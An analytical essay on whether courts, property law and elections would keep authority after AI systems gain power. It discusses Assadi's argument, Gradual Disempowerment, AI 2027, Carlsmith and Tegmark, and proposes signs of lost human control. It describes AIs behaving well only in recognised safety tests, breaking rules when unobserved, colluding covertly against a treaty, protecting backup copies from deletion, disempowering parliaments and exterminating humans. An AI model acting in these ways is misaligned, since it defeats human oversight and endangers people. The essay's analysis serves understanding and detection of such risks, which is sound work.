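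The Cherokee case is probably the most damaging to Assadi's argument. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and a favourable judgment from its Supreme Court, and the gap in technology was much smaller than the one he expects between humans and later AIs. The United States still took their land, because most voters did not see a crime against Cherokees as a threat to themselves. Assadi blames racist ideology and weak policing. AIs might have no such ideology, but they could exclude humans for other reasons, and policing could quite possibly be weak among rival AIs.

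Jefferson's plan is not very reassuring either. Assadi describes it as a partly coerced sale that might have left Native Americans with about a tenth of their land. He thinks it was economically rational, though not necessarily just. AIs could make humans a similar offer, taking nine-tenths of the human 3% and giving binding guarantees for the rest. They would gain 2.7% of all wealth and might alarm other owners much less than if they took everything.

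Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. He attributes it to an enormous technology gap and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The second explanation is doubtful, because negotiation was possible. In the early 1830s, the colonial government's agent George Augustus Robinson travelled among the surviving Aboriginal groups and persuaded many of them to stop fighting and leave. The government held around 200 people on Flinders Island. Most of them died there, and fewer than fifty were left when it closed the settlement in 1847. (Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from survivors, including women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.) The Tasmanians had no means of enforcing what Robinson had promised them.

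In both Georgia and Tasmania, settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people on it. AIs that needed space and energy but no workers would be in a similar position. Assadi can reply that the settlers and the Tasmanians had never shared a legal system, whereas AIs may have spent decades under human law before they had the power to break it. The Cherokee case makes that reply less convincing, because the Cherokee had used American courts and still lost their land.

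### Property without self-government

If AIs did keep human property law, they might keep nothing else, as Hanson's comparison with a retired foreigner implies. Someone who retires abroad can own a house there and sue a builder who damages it, but she usually can't vote and has no say in matters like defence spending. Her property is safe only as long as voters want it to be.

AIs that valued secure property would have a reason to dislike elections. If humans held 3% of the wealth but all the votes, a single 10% levy on AI wealth, shared among humans, would raise their share to 12.7%, more than quadrupling it. The AIs would therefore see an elected human parliament as one of the most likely sources of expropriation. They could respect all human property and still abolish the parliament or take away its power to tax them.

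Human courts would also be at risk. If a human judge could decide who owned a power station, AI owners would want judges who understood their contracts and worked at their speed. AI judges could replace the humans without weakening property law, and the courts might still do the same job. A powerful AI that lost a case to a human would have more reason to pay the judgment than to obey a human parliament, because it would want the same court to protect it from other AIs.

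If AIs kept human property law, it would protect people only as owners. Billions of people own almost nothing and depend on wages, relatives or public services. If AIs did all the work, those wages would disappear, and property law would not oblige anyone to feed people without savings. Their best hope might be governments, if the law still recognized them as owners. A state that kept its public land and investments could use the income to keep paying for schools, clinics and pensions after losing the power to tax AIs.

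Universities, churches and charities with large endowments would be in a better position than most governments. They need premises, an income and people who want to take part, and property law could protect the first two. A parliament could own its building and pay its members from an endowment, but it would still need AI owners to obey its laws.

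## How institutions fare in published takeover scenarios

Published scenarios about AI gaining power contain little about courts, but they describe who rules, what the rulers need and how people live, which is enough to work out roughly how a court would fare. Suppose a data centre takes so much river water for cooling that a town downstream runs short. The town sues, and the country's supreme court orders the data centre to stop. Today the owners would probably obey, because the police, the banks and most of the public would back the court. The same ruling might have much less effect once AI systems held more of the power.

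### A loss of power that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and these systems need people to do the work. The paper suggests that the need for workers may be the stronger influence, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

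Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP as pay for more than a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone pays her to work. If AI did the work, the money would stop going mainly to workers, and companies would produce for whoever had it.

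Companies would replace workers with AI even if their managers disliked doing so, because rivals that made the switch would be faster and cheaper. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for human workers, but face few equivalent requirements for AI systems. People would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would speed up the replacement. Wages might give little warning, because in a simple model in the paper they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

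States need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and they rely on most people to obey the law without coercion. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens, who in turn take less part in politics. AI could give any state a similar source of revenue, along with police and soldiers that never refuse an order.

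Culture has also depended on people, because ideas used to spread only through human minds, so an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually died out. If AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas, an idea could spread among them however much it harmed people. An early and fairly harmless case is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so the character entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

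Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can corrupt one another as well as correct each other's failures. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. A remedy for one problem can also create another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would still have money to spend, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. If it also controlled what AI systems could publish, to protect people from harmful propaganda, voters would find it harder to judge the government.

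Some invented figures show how the balance could shift. Suppose a government raises 90 a year from its people and 10 from AI companies, and that revenue from the companies doubles every two years while revenue from people stays the same. At first, a strike that halved what people paid would cost the government 45, while losing a tenth of the companies' taxes would cost it 1. The cost of the strike would stay at 45, but the cost of losing a tenth of the companies' taxes would rise to 32 after ten years and 64 after twelve. By then, the government would have more to fear from annoying the companies than from annoying its people.

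The supreme court might keep its judges, its building and its traditions throughout. In the early years the data centre's operator would obey the water ruling. Later, AI companies could warn the government that such rulings would drive them abroad, and parliament might change the water law. The town would still be short of water, even though nobody had disobeyed the court. The court's work would also change. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which AI drafts and interprets laws and perhaps decides cases, and warns that the law could become too complex for people to use without AI help. Judges might then sign rulings that they couldn't have written or checked themselves.

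AI-run companies would want somebody to enforce their contracts with one another, so they might obey such a court's judgments, even in cases worth billions. The court would then have survived in function, by the test of whether its decisions bind the strongest party. But if AI systems made those decisions and the court no longer enforced anything on people's behalf, it would no longer be a human institution, even if it kept its name.

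People could end up rich or destitute. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and a state that no longer needs its citizens treats them as a threat. The paper gives no dates. Parliaments and courts could keep their offices and procedures until someone had a reason to close them.

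### Whether votes and property could protect people

The outcome of this scenario depends on whether people can keep control of institutions that no longer need them. People would probably notice some of what was happening, and could require human oversight of important decisions or tax AI heavily. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because they sacrifice some of the benefits of AI. Companies therefore gain by evading them, and countries that adopt them fall behind countries that don't. This argument is persuasive when one country acts alone, but less so when all the leading countries adopt limits together.

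People also probably don't have to be useful to keep their influence. Pensioners do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil reserves in the North Sea in 1969, and it is still one after decades of oil money. But pensioners have children and grandchildren who work in offices, the police and the army, and workers expect to be pensioners themselves one day. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so we can't learn from history whether elections would survive in a state that could.

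People who owned shares in AI companies could keep an income after their work had lost its value. Assadi's 2026 argument for property rights offers some hope of this, if there are many AIs and each fears losing its own possessions. Beren Millidge, whom *Gradual Disempowerment* cites, argued in 2025 that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology is changing fast. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, however, which suggests that shareholders might still live comfortably after losing power.

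If individual AIs were aligned, people could also use them to defend their influence. A voter could ask her AI to watch the government for her and explain laws she couldn't understand. Kulveit and colleagues list such AI delegates as worth developing, but they don't think aligning individual systems would be enough. The voter's AI would be competing with those of companies and governments, which could probably afford more computing power. And if the AIs were misaligned, she couldn't trust her delegate.

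The decline might also be less gradual than the name implies. In Mohseni's 2026 model, exchange with an AI stops working once the AI's independence from people passes a certain level, so an institution could seem secure until shortly before the AI stopped needing it.

### Officials who only appear to govern

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a much faster story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In October 2027, the company has evidence that its most capable system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. This vote leads to the "race" ending. (In another ending, the company slows down and humans stay in control.)

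Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through the existing government. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. *AI 2027* describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always grant it.

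The ending gives some idea of how the water case would go, though it doesn't mention courts. In early 2028, Agent-5 would probably have obeyed the ruling at once, since it wanted people to trust it and could easily cool its computers another way. The court's supporters would have taken this as a sign that the law still applied to AI. A year later, the town might have had no reason to sue. Officials who take Agent-5's advice are generous to people who have lost their jobs, and they could be equally generous to a town short of water.

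In the scenario, the United States and China end their arms race in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. But the treaty exists only in form, because the two AIs, now the strongest parties in the world, have made their own binding deal that Consensus-1 will serve their goals. The deal could hold without trust because the replacement happens gradually on both sides. If one side cheated when it was 30% complete, 30% of that side's own machines would already be running Consensus-1 and would fight against it, along with all of the other side's machines.

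By then most people live on a luxurious basic income, while leaders and managers go through the motions of their old jobs. In early 2030, Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live. If it wanted the town's land, the government could approve the project and the supreme court could find the approval lawful. The state's institutions continue to exist for about two and a half years after they stop functioning, until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone and drones hunt down the rest.

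This outcome depends mainly on the assumption that the AIs give human lives no weight and soon have a robot economy that can run without people. If Consensus-1 had cared even slightly about keeping people alive, as Greenblatt thinks most AI rulers would, the officials might have gone on pretending to govern for centuries. The scenario also depends on OpenBrain being well ahead of its American competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only a month behind. Several AIs with different goals might want somebody to settle their disputes, though they could build a system for that themselves, as the American and Chinese AIs do.

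### Sharing power with an AI that nobody can remove

Carlsmith distinguishes two outcomes. In the first, misaligned AIs seek power in very damaging ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of harm. In the second, their power-seeking grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power. Between the two, people might share power with an AI they couldn't dislodge.

The main reason to doubt that sharing power with a power-seeking AI could last is that the AI would be trying to spread. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to do so. People do learn to live with some dangers they can't remove, such as the contaminated land around Chernobyl.

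During a partial takeover, most people would be alive and human governments would still control a good deal, so a human court might sometimes bind a misaligned AI. Suppose the AI runs a data centre but humans still run the power grid. If a court ordered the AI to give up some of its water, it would probably comply, because the government could otherwise cut off its electricity. It would be less likely to obey an order to delete its backup copies, because without them the government could destroy it. The court would have authority over the AI only when obeying was less bad for the AI than whatever the government could do to it.

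A court in this position would have a strong reason to avoid rulings that the AI would ignore. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court found that William Marbury was entitled to his commission as a justice of the peace, but held that it had no power to order the government to deliver it. Historians often suggest that Chief Justice John Marshall expected President Jefferson's government to ignore such an order. In the same judgment, the court claimed the power to strike down laws, so a weak court can sometimes gain power by being cautious. But Jefferson's government eventually left office, while an AI that doesn't die could keep gaining power indefinitely.

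The court would keep its partial authority until either the AI or humans broke the stalemate. If each year the AI had a 3% chance of gaining full control and humans had a 1% chance of removing it, shared power would last 25 years on average. It would have about a 2% chance of lasting a century and a 75% chance of ending in a takeover.

### Living under AI rule, or beside it

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures, including several in which people live for a long time in a world where AIs hold the most power. In the one he calls libertarian utopia, many superintelligent AIs compete and cooperate under a system whose only rule is to protect private property, including property owned by humans. Some groups of people have banned the sale of their land to non-humans, and they live there much as people do today, only richer and healthier. Elsewhere, most human landowners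 have sold a little land to AIs in return for a permanent basic income for themselves and their descendants.

The water case would then depend on who owned the river. The town would have a case only if it had a right to the water, however badly people needed it. If it did, the AIs' own rule would protect that right, and they might accept a human court's judgment about what the town owned. A human community could presumably keep whatever courts it liked within its own territory. People who had sold land would be less secure, because their great-grandchildren would need somebody to enforce the payments against far more powerful AIs.

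Tegmark doubts that this world would last. He asks why the balance between the AIs would hold for thousands of years without some of them merging or the smartest taking over, and why they would respect the property of people they didn't need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggests that the AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that our genes created us, yet we use birth control to avoid passing them on.

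Even AIs that respected property could gradually acquire most of the land. Tegmark imagines them persuading people to campaign for the right to sell land, and notes that even a committed opponent of technology might sell some to save a sick child. Falling birth rates could also end the human population within a few thousand years. If each generation were 30% smaller than the last, eight billion people would die out in about 64 generations, or roughly 1,900 years. A country of 50 million would shrink to 50,000 after about 600 years, which might leave its supreme court with very few cases.

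Communication delays give AI rulers one reason to leave local matters to local bodies. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back. Tegmark estimates that this would feel like four months to a small, fast AI, so a central ruler would find it wasteful to manage every detail. This is a good argument for some kind of local government, but the local officials needn't be human. A fast local AI judge would save the ruler as much time as a human judge and could decide more cases.

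In another of the futures, a single AI rules as a benevolent dictator. It has divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including religious ones, and enforces universal rules and each sector's own. It knows essentially everything people do, so nobody needs a trial to find out who broke a rule. It also carries out every punishment itself, because a human who punished another would be breaking the universal rule against harming people. Judges might still settle disputes between people who agreed to accept their decisions. Some people resent the AI's limits on family size, but they know challenging it would be suicidal.

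People built the dictator to make humanity flourish, so it isn't misaligned. Its rule suggests that even a kind and capable AI might leave human courts very little to do. If a misaligned AI kept people alive for its own reasons, their courts would probably have no more authority, and perhaps less. Of the twelve scenarios, the zookeeper is the closest to that situation. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises it as an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI would decide whether they could have a court.

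Courts would keep much more of their work under what Tegmark calls a gatekeeper, an AI that prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible. The supreme court could order the data centre to stop taking water, and the gatekeeper would have no reason to interfere. But the gatekeeper might secretly erase researchers' memories of work it considered dangerous, and the court would never hear a complaint because the researchers wouldn't know what they had lost.

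A protector god would be even harder to detect, because it looks after people in secret so that they can feel in control of their lives. It might have prevented the Second World War by giving Hitler a stroke. The judges could make every ruling themselves and see the authorities enforce it, without knowing which of their cases the AI had arranged. A court's authority in these last two futures could continue as long as the AI kept its original goal, since no human could take that authority away from the AI or defend it.

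### Signs that a court has lost its function

Three signs would suggest that a court had kept its form but lost its function. The authorities would stop enforcing rulings that went against AI interests, the court's budget and appointments would depend on AI consent, and no human body would be able to reverse an AI decision. None of these signs would be conclusive alone.

Counting disobeyed rulings would miss a lot. Suppose a court makes 200 rulings a year against AI-run companies and the authorities enforce 90% of them. Ten years later it makes only 20, and they enforce 95%. The enforcement rate has risen, but the number of enforced rulings has fallen from 180 to 19. An observer would also have to count the cases people no longer bothered to bring, the cases judges avoided, and the times parliament changed the law after an AI company lost. A single act of defiance is weaker evidence of decline,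 because courts sometimes recover from one. Georgia ignored the US Supreme Court's ruling on the Cherokees, but the court still binds Georgia today.

All courts depend on others for money and appointments. The president nominates American federal judges and the Senate confirms them, but the judges can still rule against both. A court's independence after an AI takeover would depend on whether it could still pay its staff and fill a vacancy if the AI systems that ran the treasury objected. An AI could also choose judges indirectly, if senators took its advice on every nominee the way officials in *AI 2027* take Agent-5's advice on almost everything.

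A formal power to reverse AI decisions is weak evidence of human control if nobody has used it recently. Officials might accept everything an AI recommends because its advice is excellent or because they can no longer refuse, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. To find out, officials would have to overrule the AI on something that mattered to its goals, then check whether their decision took effect.

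The signs would probably appear at different times in different scenarios:

| Sign | Gradual loss of power | Race ending | Shared power | AIs that respect property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings against AI interests go unenforced | late, because governments change the law first | perhaps never, because the AI avoids open defiance | early, in cases that matter most to the AI | only if the AIs' agreement breaks down |
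| Budget and appointments depend on AI consent | fairly early, through taxes | by 2028, through advice to officials | partly, if the AI runs essential services | not necessarily, if people fund their own courts |
| No human body can reverse an AI decision | gradually, with no clear date | around the start of 2028 | for some decisions, from the start | from the start, outside human land |

Other measurements might give an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws have become, how large a part AI plays in legal work, and whether democratic procedures still change what happens. They admit it is hard to measure how well a whole society serves its people, because there is often nothing outside it to compare it with.

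A government could also test its control by occasionally ordering that a decision be reversed. But an AI waiting for a better moment to seize power would have good reason to comply. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises its safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its ordinary work, and behaves well in them. A government would learn more from reversing a large decision that had real consequences for the AI. It would have to do this while people could still switch the AI off if it refused.
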